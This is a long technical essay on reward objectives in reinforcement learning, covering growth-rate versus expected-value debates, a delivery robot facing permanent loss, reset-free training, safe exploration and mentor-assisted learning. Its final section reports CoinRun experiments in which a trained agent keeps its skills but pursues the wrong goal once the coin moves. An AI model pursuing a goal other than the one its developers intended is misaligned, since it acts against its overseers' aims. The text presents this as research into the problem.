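The economist Paul Samuelson criticised the growth criterion long before ergodicity economics existed. In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing or Gambling* (1971), he accepted that someone who maximises growth will almost certainly end up richer than someone following a different fixed rule, if both play for long enough, but he denied that this makes maximising growth best for everyone. He made the case again in *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big though years to act are long* (1979).

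Three owners who value final wealth differently can illustrate his point in the coin-toss game. The first maximises expected wealth, the second the expected square root of wealth and the third the expected logarithm of wealth. Each owner's best stake is the same whether the game lasts one round or a thousand.

| What the owner maximises | Best stake | Growth of the median per round | Chance of being ahead after 1,000 rounds |
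|---|---|---|---|
| Expected wealth | 100% | −5.1% | 0.014% |
| Expected square root of wealth | 50% | 0% | 49% |
| Expected logarithm of wealth | 25% | 0.62% | 96% |

After 1,000 rounds, the third owner, who stakes 25%, is richer than the second, who stakes 50%, in about 96% of runs. But the expected square root of wealth is about 4,980 at the 50% stake and only about 1,060 at the 25% stake, because the remaining 4% of runs include some enormous wins. If the second owner really values money by its square root, they are willing to be poorer most of the time for a chance at those wins. The same is true, over any finite number of rounds, of an owner who cares only about the mean, and neither owner has made a mistake about probability.

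An owner who cares only about the mean has a stronger case for full stakes over one round than over many. Over one round, staking everything instead of 25% raises the mean from 101.25 to 105, and the player has an even chance of receiving the 150 that makes the higher mean possible. Over 1,000 rounds, the mean at full stake depends on runs too rare for anyone to see and on sums nobody could pay. If the final payout is capped at 1 million, the mean is about 13 at full stake and about 290,000 at a 25% stake, so this owner should choose the lower of the two stakes. Samuelson's logic is sound, but over long horizons the preference for full stakes depends on unlimited money, and Peters and Gell-Mann themselves point out that real amounts of money are bounded.

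Maximising the growth rate can also lead to a poor choice. Doctor and colleagues imagine a person with \$10,000 who must choose between two processes that each last three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round. Process B multiplies it by 10 with probability 0.9999 and otherwise by $10^{-200{,}000}$. A leaves the person with a thousandth of a cent, while B has a more than 99.9% chance of leaving them with \$10 million. Yet the average change in the base-10 logarithm of wealth is −3 per round for A and about −19 for B, so a growth maximiser would pick A.

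A person with logarithmic utility would make the same choice, so the objection applies to expected logarithmic utility as well as to the growth rate. Economists can avoid it more easily, because they can choose another utility function. Defenders of the growth rate can answer that a person who kept playing B would meet the disaster after about 10,000 rounds on average, but this person stops after three. The rare huge loss lowers the growth rate here, just as a few huge gains raise the mean in the coin toss at full stakes. In both cases the average depends on an outcome that is very unlikely to occur in a run of that length.

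Doctor and colleagues add that people spend money along the way, and want to avoid a few terrible months and have more money while they are raising children. A single growth rate for final wealth doesn't reflect these preferences. Outcomes that aren't amounts of something, such as being cured or injured, have no growth rate.

### The Copenhagen experiment

A person's utility function is supposed to stay the same across games, while a growth maximiser's function changes with the way wealth builds up. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) tested this difference in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* by having the same people gamble under two sets of rules for how wealth builds up.

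According to Doctor and colleagues, each person in the preprint's experiment began each treatment with about 1,000 Danish kroner (roughly \$150) and chose between two gambles with even odds in each of 312 rounds. In one treatment the gambles added or subtracted money, and in the other they multiplied wealth by a factor above or below one. At the end of a treatment, the experimenters drew 10 rounds at random and applied the results. They kept final payments between 0 and about 4,000 kroner by replacing sequences that went outside those limits.

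Suppose someone with 1,000 kroner is offered a coin toss that would leave them with either 1,500 or 600. The theory predicts that a growth maximiser will accept under additive rules, because the toss gains 50 kroner on average and every later toss would also add 500 or subtract 400. Under multiplicative rules, where each toss multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, they will refuse, because repeating the toss would shrink their wealth. The first toss has the same possible results under both rules, so a person who judged it in isolation with a fixed utility function would give the same answer both times.

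Meder and colleagues found that people took fewer risks under multiplicative rules. Participants' estimated utility functions changed between the treatments, and their risk aversion under multiplicative rules was close to the level that maximises growth. Meder and colleagues concluded that prevailing theories of decision-making do not explain the change.

Doctor and colleagues dispute that conclusion on several grounds:

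- People received only the final payment, so an economist should apply expected utility to that payment and not to each round separately. The same toss affects the final payment differently when later gains add up than when they compound, so a person with a fixed utility function may have reason to choose differently.
- Compounding is harder to judge, and people did not know in advance which gambles they would face. They may have been more cautious simply because they were less sure of the odds, or because the problem was more complicated.
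- The limits on payments meant that the processes were not purely additive or multiplicative, and the changes in different rounds were not fully independent.
- The version of prospect theory in the comparison, a psychological alternative to expected utility, left out the way people overweight or underweight probabilities. This matters even when every chance is 50%. Someone who treats a 50% chance of the better result as if it were 45% will prefer an even chance of 60 or 40 to an even chance of 90 or 10, even if they value money linearly.

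The first objection is the most damaging because it removes the difference that the experiment was meant to test. To show that a change in people's behaviour between treatments refutes expected utility theory, someone must first work out what the theory predicts for the whole sequence.

Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, ran a new version of the experiment that updated people's wealth after every trial. They preregistered their analyses and estimated a separate utility function for each set of rules. They report strong evidence for the ergodicity model's quantitative predictions and say that people adapt quickly. Updating wealth after every trial makes it more reasonable to treat each trial as a real gain or loss, but it doesn't make compounding easier to judge or, by itself, rule out a forward-looking person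 with a fixed utility function. The study isn't an independent replication, since Peters is an author and so is Oliver Hulme, who worked on the first experiment.

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, argues that the programme has produced no falsifiable implications. That seems inconsistent with a registered prediction that could have failed, although the prediction would be more convincing if no rival theory shared it. Even a perfect experiment would only show how people behave, not what a developer should train an agent to maximise.

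### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning researchers usually defend expected return with Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the idea that one can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received at each step. The coin-toss game looks like a counterexample, since an agent that maximises expected wealth almost always ends up poor.

It isn't one, because the developer is free to choose the number. Suppose the owner wants to maximise the expected value of some function $U$ of final wealth. The developer can reward each step with the change in that function:

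$$r_t = U(W_t) - U(W_{t-1}), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = U(W_T) - U(W_0).$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the expected return is the owner's expected utility minus a constant. With $U = \ln$, this is the log reward that Baumann and colleagues used in 2023, and their agent still maximised expected return with an unmodified algorithm. The problem in the first experiment was rewarding wealth itself. The logarithm has a practical advantage over most other functions, because the reward for a toss depends only on the fraction staked and how the coin lands. With a square root, the reward also depends on the agent's current wealth.

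The cancellation works only if the sum is undiscounted. With a discount factor below one, an early gain counts for more than a later loss that would otherwise cancel it. Discounting does not change the best stake in the coin toss under log rewards, because every round is the same problem, but it can matter when a task changes along the way.

The agent may also need to observe its wealth. In a 2026 review, Baumann and colleagues point out that rewards in the coin-toss game depend on earlier rewards, which violates the standard assumption that the current state contains everything relevant. Adding wealth to the state solves this, but wealth never settles into a stable range. They contrast a controller that keeps the water in a tank near a fixed level with a robot meant to cover as much distance as possible, whose position also never settles. The robot's distance per step can still be ergodic,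 as changes in wealth are when gains are additive, so an ever-changing state does not by itself make the average a bad guide.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out when Sutton's claim is true. A goal can be written as a sum of rewards if preferences between uncertain futures meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and one more, which governs how preferences change when an extra step precedes those futures. Many cautious aims violate these conditions, so the hypothesis does not hold for every goal.

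### Aims that a step-by-step reward cannot express

Expected reward sometimes fails to capture an aim only because the reward is based on too little information. Suppose an owner needs at least 12 points from two steps. The first step yields 4 or 8 by chance. In the second, the agent can take 5 points for certain or an even chance of 10 or nothing. With 8 points, it should take the 5, which guarantees success. With 4, it must gamble, because 9 points won't be enough. A reward that depends only on the current situation and action doesn't distinguish between these cases. If the developer adds the running total to the state, a single reward of 1 for finishing with at least 12 points captures the aim.

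Other aims cannot be written as an expected sum even then. Suppose an owner judges a policy by its median return. Policy A always earns 10, and policy B earns 12 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. The owner prefers B, whose median is 12. Now suppose there is a 40% chance that the run is cancelled at the start and earns nothing. A's median is still 10, but B now earns 12 only 36% of the time, so its median falls to 0 and the owner prefers A. An expected sum can't produce this reversal, because the cancellation multiplies the expected return of both policies by 0.6 and leaves their order unchanged.

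The owner has broken the independence condition, as has someone who subtracts a penalty for variance from the mean or maximises the average of the worst 5% of runs. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, Skalse and Abate (2023) derived exact conditions for when a reward that depends only on the current step can express a risk-sensitive aim. They found that it cannot express most such aims.

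Developers can still reasonably care about the median or the worst 5% of outcomes, but they can't target these just by choosing a clever reward. They need another method, such as an explicit limit on the chance of ruin or an algorithm that uses more than the mean.

Distributional reinforcement learning supplies some of what such an algorithm needs. Ordinary methods estimate the average future return of each action, whereas Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the probability of every level of return. Their network divides the possible returns into 51 values and assigns each a probability. It learns from a relation between random quantities,

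$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} r + \gamma Z(s',a'),$$

where $Z(s,a)$ is the uncertain future return after action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The sign between the two sides means that they have the same distribution. After each step, the algorithm takes its estimated distribution for the next state, shrinks it by $\gamma$, shifts it by the reward and moves the old estimate towards the result.

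A learned distribution would distinguish the three policies that all earn 10 on average, since it would show that one usually earns nothing and another can end in ruin. However, the 2017 agent still picks the action with the highest mean, so the extra information does not change its objective. A developer can make it choose by a low percentile instead, but an agent that does this separately at each step may not get the best low percentile for the whole run. Learning a distribution also still requires data, and an agent that has never encountered a rare disaster has little basis for estimating its probability.

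### Whose outcome counts

Peters and Gell-Mann set aside the case of a person who belongs to a large group that shares its winnings. This case is ordinary for software, because an operator can run many copies of one policy and move money between them.

Suppose two copies start with 100 each and bet everything on separate tosses. After every round they put their money together and split it equally. A quarter of the time both win and each has 1.5 times as much as before. A quarter of the time both lose and each has 0.6 times as much. In the remaining half, one wins and the other loses, and each ends the round with 1.05 times what it had. The growth rate is

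$$g_2 = \tfrac14\ln 1.5 + \tfrac12\ln 1.05 + \tfrac14\ln 0.6 \approx -0.002.$$

With three copies, the possible factors are 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6, with probabilities of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, so the growth rate is now positive.

| Copies that share after every toss | Growth per round | Typical wealth per copy after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.1% | $1.3 \times 10^{-21}$ |
| 2 | −0.2% | 14 |
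| 3 | +1.6% | 650 million |
| 10 | +4.0% | $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ |

Nobody has changed the policy, the coin or the expected gain of 5%. Sharing works because it reduces the spread of each round's result. For moderate gains and losses, $\ln(1+x)$ is close to $x - x^2/2$, so spread lowers growth. With $N$ independent copies, the variance of the shared result is $1/N$ of the variance for one copy, which gives

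$$g_N \approx 0.0488 - \frac{0.1013}{N}.$$

The first number is close to the growth rate of the mean, and the second is the growth a single copy loses because its results vary. Growth becomes positive just above two copies and approaches 5% per round as the group gets larger. Sharing also changes the best stake. Two copies that share do best when they bet about 49% of their wealth. They then grow by about 1.2% per round, roughly twice the best rate for one copy alone. Copies that all bet on the same toss gain nothing by sharing.

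Suppose a firm runs three copies of the full-stake policy. If the copies trade the firm's own money from one account, the account grows by about 1.6% per round in a typical run. If each copy manages a different customer's savings and the firm never moves money between them, each customer typically loses about 5% per round. Average training reward is the same in both arrangements. The firm and its customers can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether the policy is good, and a test that reports only the mean would support the firm's view.

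The timing of the sharing matters as much as the number of copies. If the copies share after every toss, one that has just lost can bet again with money from one that won. If they play separately and share only at the end, most have almost nothing left to bet by the time they share. Peters and Gell-Mann note that in the second case, the group size needed to make the expected value relevant grows exponentially with the length of the game, as does the number of simulated runs needed to estimate the mean.

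## The delivery robot: a small chance of permanent loss on every trip

Baumann and colleagues begin their 2026 paper with an example where the loss is permanent, unlike in the coin-toss game, where a player who has lost most of their wealth can still win it back. A delivery robot earns 100 points for each successful delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, and on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone in the crowd destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps and avoids the crowd.

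A successful delivery earns 90 points by the direct route and 80 by the safe one. If the robot earns nothing on a trip that destroys it, the direct route averages $0.99 \times 90 = 89.1$ points per trip, which is higher than the safe route's average. But a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually, while one that takes the safe route can keep working indefinitely.

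### When the safe route overtakes

The average of 89.1 applies only to the first trip. To earn anything on trip $k$, the robot must have survived all $k$ trips, so its expected reward on that trip is $90 \times 0.99^k$. By the twelfth trip this is 79.8, slightly less than the safe route pays. The expected total after $n$ direct trips is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} 90 \times 0.99^k = 8910\,(1 - 0.99^n),$$

compared with $80n$ for the safe route.

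| Trips | Chance that the robot on the direct route still works | Expected total, direct | Total, safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 89 | 80 |
| 10 | 90% | 852 | 800 |
| 22 | 80% | 1,767 | 1,760 |
| 23 | 79% | 1,839 | 1,840 |
| 100 | 37% | 5,649 | 8,000 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8,851 | 40,000 |

The safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip on. The direct route's expected total never passes 8,910, because a robot taking that route makes 99 successful deliveries on average before the crowd destroys it.

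Comparing the routes by number of trips puts the direct route at a slight disadvantage, because it takes half the time. If the robot always has another delivery waiting, time steps are the better measure. The safe route then overtakes the direct one at about 1,900 steps, when the robot could have attempted 190 direct trips for an expected total of 7,590 or made 95 safe trips for 7,600.

If the routes are compared by number of trips, an owner who goes by the median would accept the risk of the direct route for longer than one who goes by the mean. After 23 trips, the safe route has the higher mean total, but about 81% of robots on the direct route have scored more than they would have on the safe one. The median total on the direct route levels off at 6,120, which the safe route passes only on its 77th trip. If the routes are compared by time steps instead, the owner who goes by the median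 would prefer the safe route sooner than the other owner, from about 1,540 steps.

The robot can also switch routes between trips. Let $V$ be the points it can expect to earn after the current trip if it survives. The direct route is then worth $0.99\,(90 + V)$ and the safe route $80 + V$, so the direct route is better only when $V$ is below 910. If the deployment has a known last trip, the policy with the highest expected total takes the safe route until 11 trips remain and the direct route from then on. An agent that maximises expected return over a long deployment would therefore avoid the crowd on almost every trip.

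By the same calculation, the direct route earns more per trip if the operator can immediately replace a destroyed robot for fewer than 910 points. Training in single-trip episodes is equivalent to replacing the robot for free.

### What discounting does

Suppose the agent multiplies the value of each later trip by a factor $\delta$. Over an endless deployment, the two routes are then worth

$$\frac{89.1}{1 - 0.99\,\delta} \quad\text{(direct)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{80}{1-\delta} \quad\text{(safe)}.$$

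The two routes have equal value at $\delta = 9.1/9.9 \approx 0.92$. Below that, the direct route has the higher value however long the robot works. Longer training episodes don't help, because the agent gives too little weight to the deliveries that a destroyed robot would miss.

Most algorithms discount by time step, which also favours the direct route because its points arrive sooner. If each trip's points arrive at its end, the agent prefers the safe route only when the discount factor per step is above about 0.9992. At the common setting of 0.99, the direct route has a discounted value of about 770 and the safe route about 359. An agent trained with that setting would take the direct route through the crowd even if its estimate of the risk were exact.

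### Is expected value at fault?

Baumann and colleagues use the robot to introduce their general claim that expected return is a poor objective for an agent that runs once. The calculation above supports a narrower claim, because the average across many robots and the average along any one run agree in the long run. Every run on the direct route ends in the same absorbing state, a destroyed robot, so both averages are zero reward per trip. On the safe route both are 80, so both favour the safe route.

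In the coin toss, a longer game made the mean a worse guide to a typical run, and average-reward reinforcement learning still chose to bet everything. With the robot, a longer horizon corrects the choice, and average-reward learning would pick the safe route. The error comes from judging a policy on 22 trips or fewer and then using it for hundreds. Baumann and colleagues say of this example that "short-term averages" can mislead, which is more accurate than a claim about expected value in general.

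The same paper later describes a variation in which the two averages differ even in the long run. The robot might go to a small town or a big city, where the risks differ. Suppose the crowd in the town is harmless and the crowd in the city destroys 1% of robots per trip. A robot that always takes the direct route averages 90 per trip in the town and, eventually, 0 in the city. If each place is equally likely, the long-run average over many robots is 45, but no single robot averages that.

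Baumann and colleagues warn that maximising an average over both places may produce a policy that is wrong in each. Suppose route A earns 90 in the town and 20 in the city, route B earns 20 and 90, and route C earns 70 in both. The averages are 55, 55 and 70, so the robot picks C, although A is better in the town and B in the city. C is a sensible choice if the robot cannot tell where it is. A robot that can tell could take A in the town and B in the city, which earns 90 in both and also has the highest expected return. The robot therefore needs information about where it is, and changing the objective wouldn't supply that.

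Getting that information can be dangerous. Suppose the robot has no map and walks through the crowd to find out whether it is harmless. If the robot survives 100 trips, the chance that it is in the town rises only from 50% to 73%. If it is in the city, it has a 63% chance of not surviving those 100 trips.

### Training with and without resets

Resets make this kind of trial and error possible in training. A simulator can restore the starting position instantly, but with a real robot a person usually has to reopen the door or fetch the object that rolled away. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) measured how much current methods depend on resets. Standard training resets the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps, or every few seconds or minutes of robot time. The researchers wanted robots to train for hours or days between resets.

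They propose two ways of evaluating an agent that trains without regular resets:

- Deployed evaluation takes the policy that the agent has learned so far and tests it in fresh episodes. A robot that has practised on a door on its own gets an open door and has to close it. The score adds up, over the whole of training, how far the policy falls short of the best possible one, so learning quickly counts too.
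- Continuing evaluation takes the average reward per step over the agent's whole life, including its practice. A cleaning robot scores well if the home stays clean while it learns.

Only continuing evaluation counts what the agent loses while learning. Even so, the formula is an expectation over many possible lives.

In a first experiment, they trained a standard algorithm on a simulated cheetah and a simulated fish, and lengthened the interval between resets from 1,000 to 200,000 steps. Performance fell sharply for both. The cheetah only has to run across an endless plain, so in theory it shouldn't need resets. Its performance fell because the algorithm estimates the value of each state from its estimate for the next one, and errors built up along the longer chain of estimates. Breaking the chain every 1,000 steps solved the problem. This did not help the fish, which has to reach a target.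 Once there, it must move away before it can practise reaching the target again, and its reward doesn't encourage it to leave.

The main benchmark has six simulated tasks, with resets every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. Three of the methods are designed for learning without resets. Forward-backward learning alternates between doing the task and returning to the start. R3L alternates between doing the task and searching for unfamiliar states. VaPRL gives the agent a series of increasingly difficult intermediate goals, and the researchers used it only on the three tasks that came with demonstrations. For comparison, they ran a standard algorithm with the same infrequent resets and again with a reset every 200 to 1,000 steps. The table shows the final policy's average return in fresh episodes, with results averaged over five seeds. The maximum return is 1 for the first three tasks.

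| Task | Standard, frequent resets | Standard, rare resets | Best reset-free method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a mug to a marked place | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.98 (VaPRL) |
| Close a door | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 (forward-backward) |
| Insert a peg | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 (VaPRL) |
| Operate kitchen fittings | 1,204 | −2,705 | −2,639 (R3L) |
| Pick up a light bulb with a four-fingered hand | 2,029 | −239 | 729 (R3L) |
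| Walk to targets in a pen | −42 | −1,041 | −186 (R3L) |

The reset-free methods did well on the mug and door tasks but made almost no progress on the peg and kitchen tasks. The paper's text says R3L beat frequent resets in the walking task, but its figures show the opposite.

The two evaluations sometimes rank the methods differently. On the mug task, forward-backward learning produced a much better final policy than the standard algorithm with rare resets, scoring 0.94 against 0.32. But over all of training it earned less than half as much reward per step as the standard algorithm, because it kept undoing its own work to practise, while the standard algorithm could place the mug and stay there, collecting reward. A developer who will test the policy in fresh episodes could therefore reasonably prefer a different algorithm from an owner who lives with the robot while it learns.

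Sharma and colleagues think resets help because they keep the agent near the starting position and the goal. Without them, the gripper drifted into the corners of the table and the peg got stuck around the box it was meant to go into. But when reset-free training worked, as in the mug task, the wider experience helped policies cope with unfamiliar starting positions. When tested from positions all over the table, the policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4% of its performance, while forward-backward learning lost 14.3% and VaPRL 2%.

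The benchmark measures ruin only indirectly because its resets make losses temporary, whereas the delivery robot has no reset to undo a loss. An agent in the benchmark that knocks an object out of reach loses at most the rest of a long interval before a reset returns the object.

### Cheaper resets in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly automated resets or reduced the effort they take. *CRONOS* (2026) studies robots that handle objects using vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. When a person restores the scene less often, the robot learns less from the same amount of practice. This is partly because the models learned from demonstrations that usually began with the arm in one fixed pose, whereas in continuous practice each task begins wherever the last one ended. The robot can reduce this mismatch without help by moving its arm back to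 a standard pose. The paper also tests changing how often a person restores the scene during training, and restoring only scenes where reward is low, since low reward may mean the robot has reached a state it can't recover from.

In *ENPIRE* (2026), language-model coding agents write the reset routine. They combine existing tools for recognising objects, tracking their position and planning movements, and add checks so that the robot detects a failure and tries again. In one task, the robot practises plugging a graphics card into a motherboard. The reset routine finds the card, pulls it out while checking the grip, and carries it to a waiting position. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) uses vision-language models to run the whole practice loop. It also describes Robot-Trains-Robot, an earlier system in which a teacher robot provides resets, rewards and physical safety support to a humanoid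 learning in the real world.

These methods improve on having a person stand beside the robot all day. However, they work by undoing what the robot has done, and a routine that can remove a graphics card cannot repair one that the robot has snapped. Researchers are also still developing ways to measure these problems. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) proposes a benchmark for the drop in performance when resets disappear, and *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) sets out to measure the physical toll of practising without them.

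### Exploring only where the agent can return

An agent that faces permanent losses needs a way to learn without causing them. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) let the agent explore only places it can probably return from. They observe that most exploration algorithms assume the agent can reach any state from any other, so it can eventually make up for any mistake. They call such an environment ergodic, using the word to describe the environment rather than averages of reward. An environment where a helicopter can crash is not ergodic in this sense.

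Their rule is that if someone calls the agent back at an unannounced time $T$, it must be able to return to its home state $s_0$ with probability at least $\delta$, the safety level. (This $\delta$ has nothing to do with the discount factor above.) An exploration policy $\pi_o$ is safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{s_0,\pi_o}\!\left[\,\Pr\nolimits_{\pi_r}(\text{reach } s_0 \text{ from } S_T)\,\right] \ge \delta,$$

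where $S_T$ is the state in which the call finds the agent and $\beta$ is its belief about how the environment works. The order of the terms matters, because the agent must have one return policy that works well enough across everything it considers possible. Suppose that the way back is either the upper path or the lower path, with equal chance, and the wrong one is fatal. A way back certainly exists, but the agent doesn't know which it is, so it shouldn't go.

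A list of forbidden states can't replace a safety level for the whole deployment, because an action that is safe once can be fatal if the agent keeps repeating it. A 98% safety level over a whole deployment would allow the delivery robot only two direct trips. If the 98% applied to each trip separately, the robot could take the direct route every time and would almost surely be lost eventually.

Finding out whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it quickly in every large case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check:

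1. Compute the best return policy and a cautious estimate, for every state, of the chance of getting home. Uncertainty about the environment lowers the estimate.
2. Find the policy that explores the most while keeping the average of these estimates above the safety level.
3. Take one step, update the belief with what the agent has seen, and plan again.

They tested this in a simulation of a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of real Martian terrain. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of no more than 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. They measured exploration by how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain fell in 15,000 steps.

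| Safety level | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No safety rule | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety rule soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least, so the rule was worth having even if exploration was the only goal. Among the three levels tested, accepting more risk led to more exploration. But the 70% level permits a substantial chance that the rover can't get home, which a space agency with one rover might not accept. A rule that used only the average predicted terrain and ignored uncertainty did as badly as no rule.

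The guarantee depends on the belief the agent starts with. The rover started with satellite measurements of the heights and a rough estimate of their accuracy. A robot that wrongly believes crowds are harmless would pass the test and still enter one. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) starts from a set of states known to be safe and expands it cautiously, which takes less computation. The method is for finite environments where each action has a fixed result, so it doesn't cover an action that is safe 99 times out of 100.

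### Agents that must try everything

An agent without good prior knowledge might seem to need only enough exploration to learn the best behaviour eventually. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that even this is too much to ask in a dangerous world. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, the value of its policy approaches the best value available from its current position:

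$$V^*(h_{<t}) - V^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad\text{as } t \to \infty,$$

where $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before step $t$.

Since the comparison starts from where the agent is now, an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal because no other policy could do better from there. But the standard still requires the agent to repeat every possible behaviour infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps arising. Suppose the agent gives up some behaviour after trying it many times. In another possible environment, identical so far, trying it once more would bring maximum reward forever. To be optimal there as well, the agent has to keep trying it.

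One of those behaviours may destroy it. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows, as it did on the direct route. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would lose much of its freedom to act. Their proof assumes that the true environment never offers near-maximum reward forever.

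The theorem applies to agents that must succeed in every computable environment and explore forever. A robot whose developers have frozen its policy doesn't explore, so the theorem doesn't imply that it will be destroyed. But the theorem does show that eventual optimality is a bad requirement for an agent that keeps learning after deployment.

An agent that weighs the odds can decide to stop exploring. In one example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, but that moment may never come. Trying the second action is worthwhile at the start. After a failed attempt at step 100, the chance that it will ever give a reward has fallen to about 1%, so a Bayesian agent chooses the first action. It may miss a higher reward, but this is the right choice given its beliefs.

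### Asking for help before unfamiliar actions

The remaining option is to leave exploration to someone who can do it safely. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. When it expects to learn a lot, it is more likely to hand control to a mentor and watch. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often. The mentor has to be safe but doesn't have to be good at the task. Mentee is an idealised agent that keeps a probability for every computable environment, which no real computer can do.

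Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid that requirement. They score an agent by its chance of getting through all $T$ steps without a catastrophe, which is a product:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

Here $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$ when the agent takes action $y_t$ in situation $x_t$. For the delivery robot on the direct route, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over all $T$ steps is $0.99^T$. The agent never sees these chances and learns only by asking a mentor what to do.

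They assume what they call local generalisation, meaning that advice from a similar situation is nearly as good as advice for the current one. Even then, their first result shows that in the worst case an agent must either keep asking for help at a steady rate or almost certainly fail. In that case, the possible situations fall into many groups, each with its own correct action, and help in one group is no use in the others. If there are more groups than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them. Local generalisation keeps the risk from each wrong guess small, but over a long run the risks accumulate until catastrophe is nearly certain, even if the mentor would have been perfectly safe.

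The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent keeps a weighted set of guesses about the mentor's policy and, at each step, picks one to propose an action. It asks the mentor if the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took that action. It also asks at random now and then to improve its guesses. As $T$ grows, the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks goes to zero.

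It may take a very long time to get there. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, the bound on questions over $T$ steps grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million steps, that is about 100,000 questions when $n = 1$ and about 720,000 when $n = 10$. A camera image contains far more than ten numbers. The bound covers the worst case, so a real agent may need much less help, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

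A robot that never leaves the depot avoids catastrophe but delivers nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to reward. It describes a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help or prior knowledge, no algorithm can tell which is which. With a mentor and local generalisation, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks for help goes to zero. The paper compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and then acts independently. An agent that falls into a trap therefore can't meet this standard just by doing its best there, although it could meet the standard of asymptotic optimality that way.

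For the delivery robot, these guarantees depend on how safely the mentor acts. A mentor who takes the safe route teaches the robot to take it without testing the crowd, but one who walks through the crowd teaches it to accept the same 1% risk. Local generalisation can also fail if a dangerous street looks much like a harmless one. The mentor also has to answer before the agent acts, which suits a car with a backup driver better than the Mars rover, whose signals take 16.6 minutes to arrive.

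## CoinRun: high reward in training and the wrong goal afterwards

The delivery robot's streets never change, and its training average is misleading only because it covers too few trips. In the video game CoinRun, the average is misleading because one object has moved between training and testing, although the time limit stays the same.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and the coin is the only reward. The level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps. A program generates the levels, so researchers can have as many as they like.

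### The experiment

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) is an early version of the 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues. The researchers trained an agent with PPO, the algorithm from the coin-toss experiments, on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The coin was in its usual place during training, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places that the agent could still reach, the agent kept dodging enemies and jumping over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level.

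In this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what its developers rewarded. "Goal" here means only a description that helps predict what the agent does, and the agent need not represent it internally. Koch and colleagues think such failures may be more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, because a more capable agent can do more damage when pursuing the wrong goal.

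In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent collected the coin in 59.1% of them. An untrained program that picked at random between running right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.5%, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it had learned even a partly correct goal. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In some levels, it ran past the coin and then jumped against the end wall until time ran out.

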